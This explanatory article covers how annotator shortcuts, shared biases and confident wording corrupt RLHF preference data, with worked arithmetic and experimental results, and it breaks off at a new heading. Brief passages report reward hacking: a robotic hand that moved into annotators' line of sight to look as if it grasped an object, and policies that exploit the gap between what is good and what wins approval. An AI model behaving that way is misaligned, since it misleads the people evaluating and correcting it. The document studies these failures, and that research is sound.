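# How Bias and Limited Attention Distort Human Preference Judgments Used to Train AI

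## How comparisons train a model, and when a comparison is a mistake

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Usually, a person reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers gather thousands of these picks and train the model to write the kind of output that people pick. The method suits qualities such as helpfulness or tact, which most people recognise more easily than they can define. Its present form dates from 2017, and Procaccia (2026) still calls it the standard approach to aligning frontier models, the most capable models of the day. AI models now also supply some of the judgments. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is not publicly known how much of the data behind the latest models comes from people.

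Annotators, who judge the outputs, do not always pick the one their own criteria favour. Sometimes they skim, or they lack the knowledge to check a claim, or a confident tone sways them. A model trained on their picks learns from these errors too.

### From the annotator's screen to the policy

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day, and an annotator compares two outputs. Output A gives the correct limit with qualifications. The annotator chooses output B, which gives a wrong limit in one short, confident sentence.

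Annotators work from written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail an early example, the process OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, wrote instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time, and the team split each ranking into all its pairs, so four outputs gave six pairs and nine gave 36. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor. An annotator who misjudges one of nine outputs can therefore get eight pairs wrong, usually with no second judgment to check them against.

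Other developers ask for a graded answer, such as a position on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert explains that they usually reduce it to a binary choice before training, which removes any sign of the rater's hesitation. The result is a pairwise comparison, made up of a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected one. "Chosen" means only that the output was judged better than the rejected one, and both may be wrong.

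Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, a language model that they have altered to return a single number, or score, for any output. The link between scores and choices is an assumption called the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A chosen over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

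The rationality parameter β measures how reliably choices follow the difference in scores. If A scores one point higher, annotators choose it 73% of the time when β is 1, 95% of the time when β is 3, and half the time when β is zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the formula to a simple model in which the annotator perceives each option's worth with some random error and picks whichever looks better. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the logistic formula. The survey also points out that β cannot be estimated from ordinary choices, because doubling β and halving every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Estimating it requires calibration items whose true scores the researchers already know. Most work sets β to 1 instead.

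For a single comparison, the training loss in Lambert's derivation is

loss = −log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. If the reward model gives both outputs the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen output is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 when it is two points behind. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. If 80 of 100 annotators choose B over A, the loss for that pair is lowest when B leads by log(80/20), or 1.39 points. In practice, few pairs have 100 judgments, and the reward model pools what it learns across similar pairs, but the scores still come to reproduce the proportions in which people choose. The loss is calculated only from the model's scores and the annotators' choices, so it does not include the correct dose of the painkiller.

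The last step trains the policy, the model that will write outputs for users. It writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point, so that training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − (1/η) log[π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)],

where x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy and π₀ the model before this step. The optimisation pressure η sets how strongly training pushes the policy towards high scores; a larger η means a weaker penalty. Without any penalty, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) recount in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, language models often learn to write nonsense that happens to score well. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons,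 but the comparisons, with whatever errors they contain, are the same.

The method worked despite this. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the original GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT invented facts less often on tasks where the prompt supplied them. Errors in comparisons still matter because they can make a model worse in some ways while it improves in others.

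### Random error and systematic bias

A stated preference is the criterion that an annotator says, or has accepted, a choice should follow. In the painkiller example, it might be factual accuracy. Annotators fall short of such criteria partly because of bounded cognition, meaning the limits of time, attention, memory and knowledge that make people judge by shortcuts. An annotator can tell without effort that a sentence sounds confident, but has to search for a source and read it carefully to check a dose. The idea comes from bounded rationality, a term that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s to describe how people who cannot weigh every option settle for one that is good enough.

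A shortcut can produce two sorts of error, with very different consequences for training. Random errors are independent between judgments and favour no particular feature: a slip of the mouse, a lapse at the end of a shift. A systematic bias leans the same way across judgments or annotators, for example towards confident wording. The Bradley-Terry formula has room for the first sort, since more slips simply mean a lower β. To represent the second, one has to add a term. Let c(A) and c(B) measure how confident each output sounds, and let b be the weight that annotators give to confidence against their own criterion. Then

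P(A chosen over B) = logistic(β[r(A) − r(B) + b(c(A) − c(B))]).

A reward model trained on these choices learns r + bc as the score. We can't tell from the choices alone whether b measures a bias or a real liking for confident prose. Random error brings the scores of good and bad outputs closer together but leaves them in the right order, and enough data will recover that order. If b is large, the order of some pairs is reversed, and more data of the same kind only reinforces the reversal.

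Some researchers have included lapses in their model of the annotator. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2017 version in which annotators follow the formula 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. The predicted probability of either choice therefore never exceeds 95%, which keeps the reward model from fitting every random mistake but doesn't correct errors that consistently favor one kind of response.

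Random inattention can still bias a reward model if the lapses all count against outputs whose merit is hard to see. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of output. Annotators always recognise that the first is worth 1. The second is worth 10, but they notice its merit only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. The first kind therefore wins 60% of comparisons, so a reward model would rank it higher, although the second is worth far more and its average rating, misses included, would still be 4 (10 × 0.4).

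### Agreement between annotators

Developers often check annotations by measuring how often annotators agree. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, which had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. They called these rates quite high.

Five annotators judge the same pair independently, and each has a 70% chance of picking the output that is in fact better. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

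10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

Pooling the annotators' judgments raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%. Any two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%.

Now give the same five people the painkiller question, and suppose that the confident wording of the wrong answer leaves each of them only a 20% chance of being right. They still decide separately, without conferring; what they share is the inclination. The majority is right with probability

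10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.058.

Pooling lowers the chance of a correct judgment on the painkiller question from 20% to 5.8%. Yet two annotators agree on that question 68% of the time (0.04 + 0.64), ten percentage points more than on the ordinary question. Adding annotators widens the gap in accuracy between the two questions. With 25 annotators, the majority is right about 98% of the time on the ordinary question and about once in 2,700 times on the painkiller question.

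The reason is that the agreement rate, p² + (1 − p)², stays the same if p and 1 − p are swapped. If every comparison in the InstructGPT data had been equally hard, an agreement rate of 72.6% would fit annotators who were right 84% of the time or 16% of the time equally well. The lower figure is implausible for a whole dataset, but it could hold for part of one, and the average agreement rate would hardly show it. If one in ten ordinary items is replaced with one like the painkiller question, agreement rises from 58% to 59%, while the accuracy of the majority falls from 83.7% to 75.9%.

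The reward model learns the annotators' mistake. The loss is lowest when it scores the better output log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, higher on the ordinary question and the wrong answer 1.39 points higher on the painkiller question. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons does not expose this, because the same sort of annotator made them. The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen output higher. On the painkiller question, a reward model's accuracy is 80% if it scores the wrong dose higher and 20% if it scores the right dose higher.

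In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications of the method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels had trained it. Success on such a test shows that the model fits those people's judgments, but not whether the judgments capture what matters.

### The 2023 classification of annotator failures

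Casper and colleagues made the best-known attempt to sort these failures. They called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that was no longer RLHF. They classed simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks would reduce them. They also counted annotators' harmful biases and opinions as tractable, since better selection and training might address them, along with cases where annotators cannot see everything relevant. In their example of such a case, researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, but the annotators saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of to the object.

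Two failures were classed as fundamental. The first is that people cannot evaluate hard tasks well, even with full information and ample time. In a 2022 study of summaries, cited as evidence, evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors. The second is that people can be misled, so a model in training can learn to exploit the difference between what is good and what wins approval.

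The survey calls the line between the classes soft, and it seems softest for mistakes that come from bounded cognition. An annotator who skims for lack of time is also misled by a confident falsehood. Whether this lapse remains a small, tractable problem depends less on the annotator than on whether training steers the policy towards outputs that exploit it. The survey also notes that mistakes can correlate across annotators, while the standard formalism treats differences between annotators as noise. In the invented case above, that treatment is a poor assumption because the annotators' mistakes are correlated.

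### Three reasons for the same click

In the example so far, the wrong dose makes the annotator's error obvious, but most comparisons have no such clear sign. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey of RLHF, describe the feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. A single record does not show which of these explains a choice. Three annotators might all choose output B for different reasons. The first accepted accuracy as the criterion but did not notice that the dose was wrong. The second noticed, but thinks a short answer with a slightly wrong figure serves an anxious reader better than a correct one that the reader will abandon halfway. The third took an instruction to reward "helpful" outputs to mean brief ones and followed it faithfully.

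The first annotator made a mistake. The second has different values, and even if those values seem misguided, the choice that follows from them isn't a mistake. The third answered a different question from the one the developers meant to ask. All three choices produce the same line of data, so the loss function treats them alike, but they need different remedies. The first annotator needs more time or a fact-checker, the second case needs a fair way to weigh disagreement, and the third annotator needs clearer instructions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that other annotators have no settled view and form one on the spot.

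Whether a label counts as wrong depends on what it is for. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF combines two older practices, survey research and content moderation. It resembles a survey because it collects and aggregates people's judgments, and it resembles moderation because the result determines what a model may produce. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards, including construct validity, which is whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. Survey researchers already have terms for what can go wrong with an answer. In *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, Eckman, Kern and colleagues list ways that wording, order and the individual annotator affect labels.

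Survey answers and moderation decisions have different standards of error, and a comparison is partly both. A survey answer is wrong if it doesn't match what the respondent thinks, however unusual that opinion is, while a moderation decision is wrong if it misapplies the rule, whatever the moderator thinks. The second annotator above gave a good survey answer, but it was a bad moderation decision if the rule was to put accuracy first.

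*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a label can play. On the extension model, annotators should answer as the designers would. A label is wrong if the designers disagree with it, and they may overrule it freely. InstructGPT largely fits this model, because its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and used agreement with their own labels to select annotators. On the evidence model, a label is testimony about a fact (is this dose correct?) or a community's views (would people find this offensive?), and it is wrong if the testimony is false. On the authority model, annotators act as a small legislature that represents the public. Developers have a reason to follow the annotators' choice because of who made it, so within reasonable bounds there is no independent right answer against which to judge that choice.

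These roles also determine which checks make sense. Coyne holds that agreement between annotators is a suitable check for the extension model and for evidence about facts, because it suggests that people are converging on a real standard, but not where annotators are supposed to represent a range of views. The painkiller arithmetic gives a reason to qualify the first claim. Annotators can agree because they all favor the same tone of voice, and then agreement is a bad check even for facts. The argument for trusting a majority assumes that each annotator is right more often than not, and a shared bias makes that assumption false.

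Vague instructions make it unclear which role an annotator has. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that an annotator could tell whether this meant company policy, personal judgment or community standards. If so, their labels mix all three, which may partly explain why agreement rates are often low. Some of the apparent annotator error in such data is probably the third annotator's kind, and is the fault of whoever wrote the instructions.

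### Yardsticks

We can call a choice mistaken only by a standard independent of the choice itself, and changing the standard can change whether the choice counts as a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who preferred a useful answer with a false detail could have followed the instructions in the first phase and broken them in the second.

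Studies of annotator error have used several kinds of yardstick.

| Yardstick | A choice is mistaken if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A scoring rule that the experimenters explain to annotators | it favours the outcome with the lower score | annotators may understand the rule without adopting it |
| Facts that someone checks with more time or expertise | it rewards a false statement or overlooks one | checkers err too, and people value more than accuracy |
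| An answer key or a set of software tests | it favours a wrong answer or a program that fails | few tasks have results that anyone can check this way |
| The annotator's own judgment of the same item at another moment | the two judgments conflict | the conflict does not identify the wrong one, and people change their minds |
| Traces of how the annotator worked, such as reading time | the annotator cannot have read the outputs properly | a hasty choice may still be right |

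The firmest standards for judging a comparison mistaken exist mainly where developers least need human comparisons. In mathematics, for instance, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without an annotator, as Lambert describes. People's comparisons matter most for advice, explanation and conversation, which have no answer key. Evidence about people's errors therefore comes largely from questions with known answers, and applying it to open-ended questions assumes that people use the same shortcuts when nobody can check. That seems likely, since the lack of an answer key gives an annotator no extra time or knowledge, but it is an inference. Experimenters can avoid part of this difficulty by writing a scoring rule themselves, which fixes the right answer in advance for any pair of outcomes they show.

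## Choices by annotators who were told exactly how outcomes are scored

Experimenters who invent a task can tell annotators what every event in it is worth. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) did this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using a simulated delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and both end the trip. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin on a square adds $1, and a roadblock subtracts $1. People recruited online learned these payoffs, drove the van themselves on practice maps, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, usually three moves long.

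The payoffs are the standard for judging annotators' choices, and under any reading of them, hitting a sheep is worse than avoiding it. Of 143 people, 58 did poorly on a quiz about the rules. Of the 85 who passed, 35 preferred a clip with a sheep collision to one without at least once. The researchers dropped both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 choices. These 35 cases show that people who can state a rule may still break it in a long session, but not how often they do, because one such choice was enough to be dropped. With both groups excluded, the results describe only the more careful annotators.

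### Partial return and regret

For most other pairs, the payoffs do not determine which clip is better. Each move has a set payoff, but a clip usually ends before the trip does, so the annotator still has to decide whether to count only what happened in the clip or also where the van ended up.

Most research on RLHF assumes that people count only what happened. The sum of the rewards in the clip is its partial return, and it takes the place of the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V be the value of a square, meaning the most money the van can still make from there if it drives perfectly. When every move has a predictable effect,

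regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)].

Suppose two clips start on the same square, worth 40. In the first, the van takes a shortcut over brick. The three moves score −5 in total and end on a square worth 45, so the regret is 40 − (−5 + 45) = 0. In the second, the van drives three squares the wrong way on an ordinary road. These moves score higher, at −3 in total, but the best plan is now to drive back, so the van ends on a square worth 37 and the regret is 40 − (−3 + 37) = 6.

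The wrong turn has a higher partial return (−3) than the shortcut (−5). With β at 1, an annotator who judges by partial return picks the wrong turn 88% of the time, while one who judges by regret picks the shortcut 99.8% of the time. Both annotators know the payoffs and apply them correctly, but each would look badly mistaken to a researcher who assumed they were judging by the other measure.

Partial return and the general form of regret also differ when chance affects the result of a move. If someone buys a lottery ticket at bad odds and wins, partial return counts the winnings, but regret still counts the purchase as a mistake because it compares what each action is worth on average.

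### How well each account fits

Knox and colleagues measured how well each account predicted the 1,812 choices, using the same kind of loss that trains a reward model. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, partial return 0.620, and regret 0.573. The last two losses correspond to giving the actual choice a probability of about 54% and 56%, so regret fits better, but neither account predicts individual choices well.

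The researchers tested whether lapses explained the rest by adding a fixed chance that the annotator answers at random, as in the 2017 model that Kaufmann and colleagues describe. To their surprise, this did not lower the loss under either account. Fitting the weights on the three parts of regret to the data did lower it, to 0.548. People gave the clip's rewards and its end square almost equal weight (1 and 0.94) but the start square only about half as much (0.53), so they gave a clip some credit for having begun in a good place. Judged by regret, that is a systematic bias. It could also be a reasonable way to answer a question about which clip is better, if "better" includes how well things stand at the end.

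Which account is used also matters for training. The researchers divided the choices into training sets, estimated the payoffs from each set under each account, and then checked how the van would drive based on those estimates. With sets of roughly 18 to 90 choices, the regret account produced near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more choices, both accounts always produced it.

That second result makes partial return look better than it is, because the researchers had collected extra comparisons specifically to help it. Without them, partial return always led to driving that was worse than random moves. It failed because adding the same amount to the payoff of every move changes the totals of two equally long clips equally, so choices between the clips contain no information about that amount. If the learned payoff per move is +1 instead of −1, the van gets the highest total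 by never reaching its destination.

A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines what happens when annotators judge by regret but training assumes they judge by partial return. The reward model then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. If it learns this perfectly, the best action in every state scores zero and all others score below zero, so a policy that maximises the score still behaves optimally. Estimation errors, however, can give a loop of actions a positive total score, and the policy may then repeat that loop for ever. The mistaken assumption therefore does little harm as long as someone checks for such loops, which may help explain why methods that assume partial return work as well as they do.

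### Changing the display, the training and the question

If people do not choose the way an algorithm assumes, developers can change the algorithm or try to change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach, mostly on the same delivery task. They randomly assigned annotators to a control group, a group steered towards partial return or a group steered towards regret.

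In the first experiment, annotators saw each clip's partial return or its regret on screen, but nobody told them to use the number. In the second, they learned to calculate partial return or the equivalent of regret, and practised on 18 pairs, most of them with feedback. They also learned which ways of choosing to avoid; the partial-return group, for instance, had to ignore whether a van looked likely to earn more later. In a variant, annotators learned the rule on the delivery task and then made choices on an unfamiliar one, with a spaceship and new payoffs. In the last experiment, only the question changed. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

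The table shows the share of choices that matched each account, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers steered towards that account.

| Change | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
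| Wording of the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without any intervention, people's choices were closer to regret than to partial return in every experiment, so there was more room to move them towards partial return. Even changing the question's wording moved them about ten percentage points in that direction. The figures for training also include an effect of wording, because the trained groups saw a new question, such as which path had "the highest score so far".

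A quarter of the choices in the trained partial-return group still did not match the rule, even though the annotators had learned it, practised it and read a question that named it. Some of these choices may have been between tied options, since any three moves on plain road score the same, so a quarter is better treated as an upper limit on how often the annotators lapsed.

The failure on the spaceship task is more informative about bounded cognition. Regret is harder to work out than partial return because annotators have to imagine the best route from the end of each clip. On seven-point scales, annotators taught regret found it harder to stay focused than those taught partial return (2.4 against 1.2) and rated themselves worse at the calculation (4.6 against 6.0). They agreed with their rule far more (6.6 against 4.8), yet their choices followed it no more often than those of people who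 had never heard of it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue from learning two tasks and a difficult rule in one sitting. With ten people per group, that explanation is plausible but not established, and the control group's choices already matched the regret rule 72.9% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

The exclusions are another reason for some caution. In the same-task training experiment, the researchers discarded and replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 in the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Learning regret may have made people understand the task better, but the experiment still compares nearly everyone in one group with about half of the people in each of the other two. In the question experiment, the researchers discarded 33 of 60 people.

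Wording also had unintended effects. The researchers chose their questions by a ranked vote among themselves. When they added tunnels that moved the van to a random exit, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards judging by where the van ended up, even when that depended on luck. The match between people's choices and that way of judging rose only slightly, from 67.8% to 69.4%, but by a measure of statistical fit, the choices moved significantly towards regret.

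### What annotators believe about the agent

Regret assumes that an annotator imagines perfect driving after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replaced the perfect driver with whatever driver the annotator expects. Their model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, but a clip's score now adds up how much better or worse each action is than what the expected driver would do on average, with all future rewards calculated for that driver. (Later rewards may also count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.)

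In the earlier example, suppose the shortcut ends near a sheep, and the annotator thinks there is a 10% chance that this van will hit it. The end square is then worth 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × (−50) = 35.5 instead of 45. Including the penalty for moves, the shortcut totals 30.5 and the wrong turn 34. The annotator should now pick the wrong turn, which is the correct choice if the van really is that likely to hit the sheep. The correct choice therefore depends on how likely the agent is to make such a mistake, which the payoffs don't include and the annotator may not know.

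Dandekar and colleagues defined the ideal belief as one that leads to the best policy obtainable from a given set of comparisons. It is a theoretical reference point, and they do not propose to calculate it. Suppose an annotator's estimate of one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ. Their theorem states that

return with the mistaken belief ≥ return with the ideal belief − δ/(1 − γ).

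The mistaken belief can make the policy switch to a worse action in that state, losing at most δ per visit. In the worst case the agent is in that state at every step, and the discounted losses add up to δ(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is δ/(1 − γ). If δ is 6 and γ is 0.9, the loss cannot exceed 60. It will usually be much smaller, and a second version of the bound multiplies each mistake by how often the agent visits the state. The theorem covers comparisons of single actions, choices without random error, and a policy that stores a separate action for every state. A language model does not store actions separately, so training it on one prompt changes its behaviour on others. The extension to several mistakes uses only the largest δ and seems to hold only if the mistakes are in different states. If an annotator overrates one action by 6 and underrates its rival in the same state by 6, the two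 errors can together reverse a true difference of nearly 12.

The researchers then simulated both the annotator and the agent on a small grid with cliffs. The agent made a random move some fixed share of the time, and the simulated annotator assumed a share that could be wrong. When the agent never moved at random, the correct assumption led to an average return of 7.92, and an assumption of 30% random moves led to 1.71. When the agent moved at random half the time, the correct assumption led to −7.36, and an assumption of no random moves led to −8.45 because the policy learned to walk too close to the cliffs. But when the true share was 10%, the correct assumption led to only 1.47, and an assumption of no random moves led to 3.11. Accurate beliefs helped in three of the four cases, so the simulations only partly support the theory.

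Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's beliefs matter by recruiting 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips that showed only legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other, for example overtaking a slow driver or staying behind. After attention checks and some random removals to equalise the groups, 138 people remained.

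People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The researchers described the effect as small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. A crash video might make anyone more anxious about traffic, whatever they think of the car. When the researchers asked which skills the car still needed to learn, people who had seen the crash were more critical of its safety, which suggests that the video affected their beliefs about the car. It could also have changed how much they cared about safety.

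### From the delivery van to text

The partial return and regret accounts agree in the simplest comparisons of text. Knox and colleagues pointed out that, in a setting without chance, the two give the same answer when both clips begin in the same state and both end the task, because no future reward is left to value. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the user reads the answer and leaves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise note that most RLHF for language models concerns single steps, where the two accounts differ little.

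They return when an output is a step towards something else. In the painkiller example, a third output might give no dose yet and ask about the user's other medicines. An annotator who judges only the output itself would probably reject it, while one who considers what could follow might prefer it to the other two. The belief account matters here too, because the question is only worth asking if the model will make good use of the reply. Neither choice is an error unless the developers have said which way to judge.

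In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues showed that developers of chat models had in effect already treated annotators' judgments as reflecting regret. The developers trained on judgments of single turns and then had the policy maximise the score of each turn with no regard for later ones. This is hard to justify in a conversation of many turns if the score is a reward in the ordinary sense, but it is correct if the score reflects regret, because the annotator has already taken the later turns into account.

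The numbers from the delivery task do not carry over to language models. Nobody can write down what each sentence of an answer is worth, so researchers cannot show annotators that value or calculate what percentage of their choices match it. The change of wording transfers easily, which is why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest it for language models. The finding about fatigue probably transfers too. An annotator may sincerely endorse accuracy as a criterion and still find it too laborious to work out 50 times in a row, as with the best route from a square in the delivery task.

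### Whether training removes error or hides it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they try to change only how annotators turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. The delivery task's true payoffs are known, which makes it possible to check the effect of training. Training people in regret made their choices match the regret model better and led to near-optimal driving more often. Training them in partial return raised the match with that model by 22 points, but the payoffs learned under it often led to poor driving. The researchers had picked clips at random this time, and too few contained the information that partial return needs. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of the missing kind improved the results.

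Suppose developers train annotators to prefer the shorter of two text answers. Agreement between annotators would rise, and so would the reward model's pairwise accuracy, since length is easy to learn. But a short answer with the wrong dose would win more often than before, because annotators who would otherwise have caught the mistake would now follow the rule. The comparisons would not record their objections, so developers would see only the higher agreement and accuracy.

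Training can remove error when it helps people apply a criterion they already hold, but it hides a disagreement when it replaces their criterion with another. One easy way to tell these cases apart is to ask annotators whether they agree with the rule they were taught. After the same-task training, annotators rated how often they agreed with it, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those taught regret averaged 6.3 and those taught partial return 4.2, although the share of choices that matched the rule was practically the same in both groups.

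## Confident wording and missed factual errors

A news summary has no payoffs like those in the delivery task, so to show that an annotator misjudged a summary, researchers have to check it more carefully than the annotator did. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared annotators' judgments with their own careful labelling of errors. They used older models, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, so their error rates don't show how often current models get facts wrong. Their findings about how people read are less likely to be out of date.

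### Ratings of quality and marks for errors

The researchers began with 900 outputs: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of error each output contained, such as making false statements, misreporting the request, repeating itself or refusing a reasonable request. Other crowdworkers rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important.

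Hosking and colleagues then used the error marks to predict the quality ratings with Lasso regression. This method estimates how much the rating falls when each kind of error is present, and drops the kinds that add too little to the prediction. It kept six of the ten. Refusals lowered ratings most, while false statements and misreporting of the request lowered them much less. The four dropped kinds each occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to, say, harmful content.

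The low weight on false statements could mean that the quality raters did not notice them, or that they noticed and did not much mind. Only the first would be a mistake, since the raters were free to choose their own criteria. The experiment does not show which is true, because the people who marked errors did not rate quality. The weight could also be low simply because the people marking errors missed many false statements, which would leave inaccurate outputs listed as accurate in the data.

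Another result suggests that part of the problem was that raters failed to notice errors. The people who marked errors also gave each output a quality score at the end, and their scores followed the errors more closely than the scores from people who only rated quality. Looking for errors seems to have changed their opinion of the whole output, though they may also have felt obliged to lower the score after marking a statement as false.

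### How a poor impression spreads

As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer should be rated poorly for relevance, but its factual accuracy does not depend on the prompt. The researchers instructed raters to count correct information as factual even if it was irrelevant.

Annotators rated the mismatched answer below the other one more than 97% of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. They also marked it more often as factually wrong and as contradicting itself. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which annotators form an early opinion of the whole answer and let it influence their judgment of each part. This would explain why marks for factual errors got worse but marks for refusal did not, since factual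 errors are harder to spot and annotators would rely more on their general impression. Some annotators may have thought that an answer to the wrong question counts as factually incorrect, but that would not explain the extra marks for self-contradiction.

### The same models, more or less sure of themselves

If a bad impression makes an answer seem less accurate, a confident tone might make it seem more accurate. To test this, the researchers generated 1,500 new outputs and added instructions, hidden from annotators, to the prompts. One asked the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for complex and technical language. As before, one group of annotators marked errors and another rated quality. A third group rated assertiveness and complexity,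 and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

Changing a text's tone can also change how many errors it actually contains, so the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves for each kind of error. They excluded refusals from the comparison, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. The table shows the share of the remaining outputs in which each group found a factual error.

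| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers flagged factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious text, about a fifth of that rate in text generated with no instruction about tone, and less than a tenth in assertive text. The two groups also ranked the three tones in opposite orders, so a developer who relied on the crowdworkers would conclude that the assertive outputs were the most accurate, when the researchers found them the least accurate.

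These annotators were asked about factual accuracy and told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. A reader may have good reasons to like a confident answer, but those reasons don't make its false statements true. The experiment can therefore show that annotators failed to follow an accepted criterion, which the quality ratings could not show.

Annotators may have missed factual errors because they spent little time on each pair of outputs. They earned £0.60 for marking errors in a pair, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in two texts. They could hardly have looked up every claim, and they had less reason to look up claims that were worded confidently.

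The crowdworkers also overlooked repetition, which anyone can find by reading, so lack of knowledge does not fully explain the errors they missed. They marked repetition in 1.2% of assertive outputs, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. For complex outputs, the figures were 3.2% and 15.2%. Complexity did not significantly affect the crowdworkers' marks for factual errors.

The researchers' labels are good enough to establish the main finding but not every number in the table. With 300 checked outputs across five conditions, each percentage is based on about 50 to 60 outputs. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The hidden instructions changed more than tone. Cautious outputs tended to be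 shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, and the false claims in assertive outputs may have been harder to check. The experiment therefore measures the effect of telling a model to sound sure, not the effect of confident wording on otherwise identical text.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models rate machine-written answers with intentional flaws. Some answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

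### When a liking for confidence is reasonable

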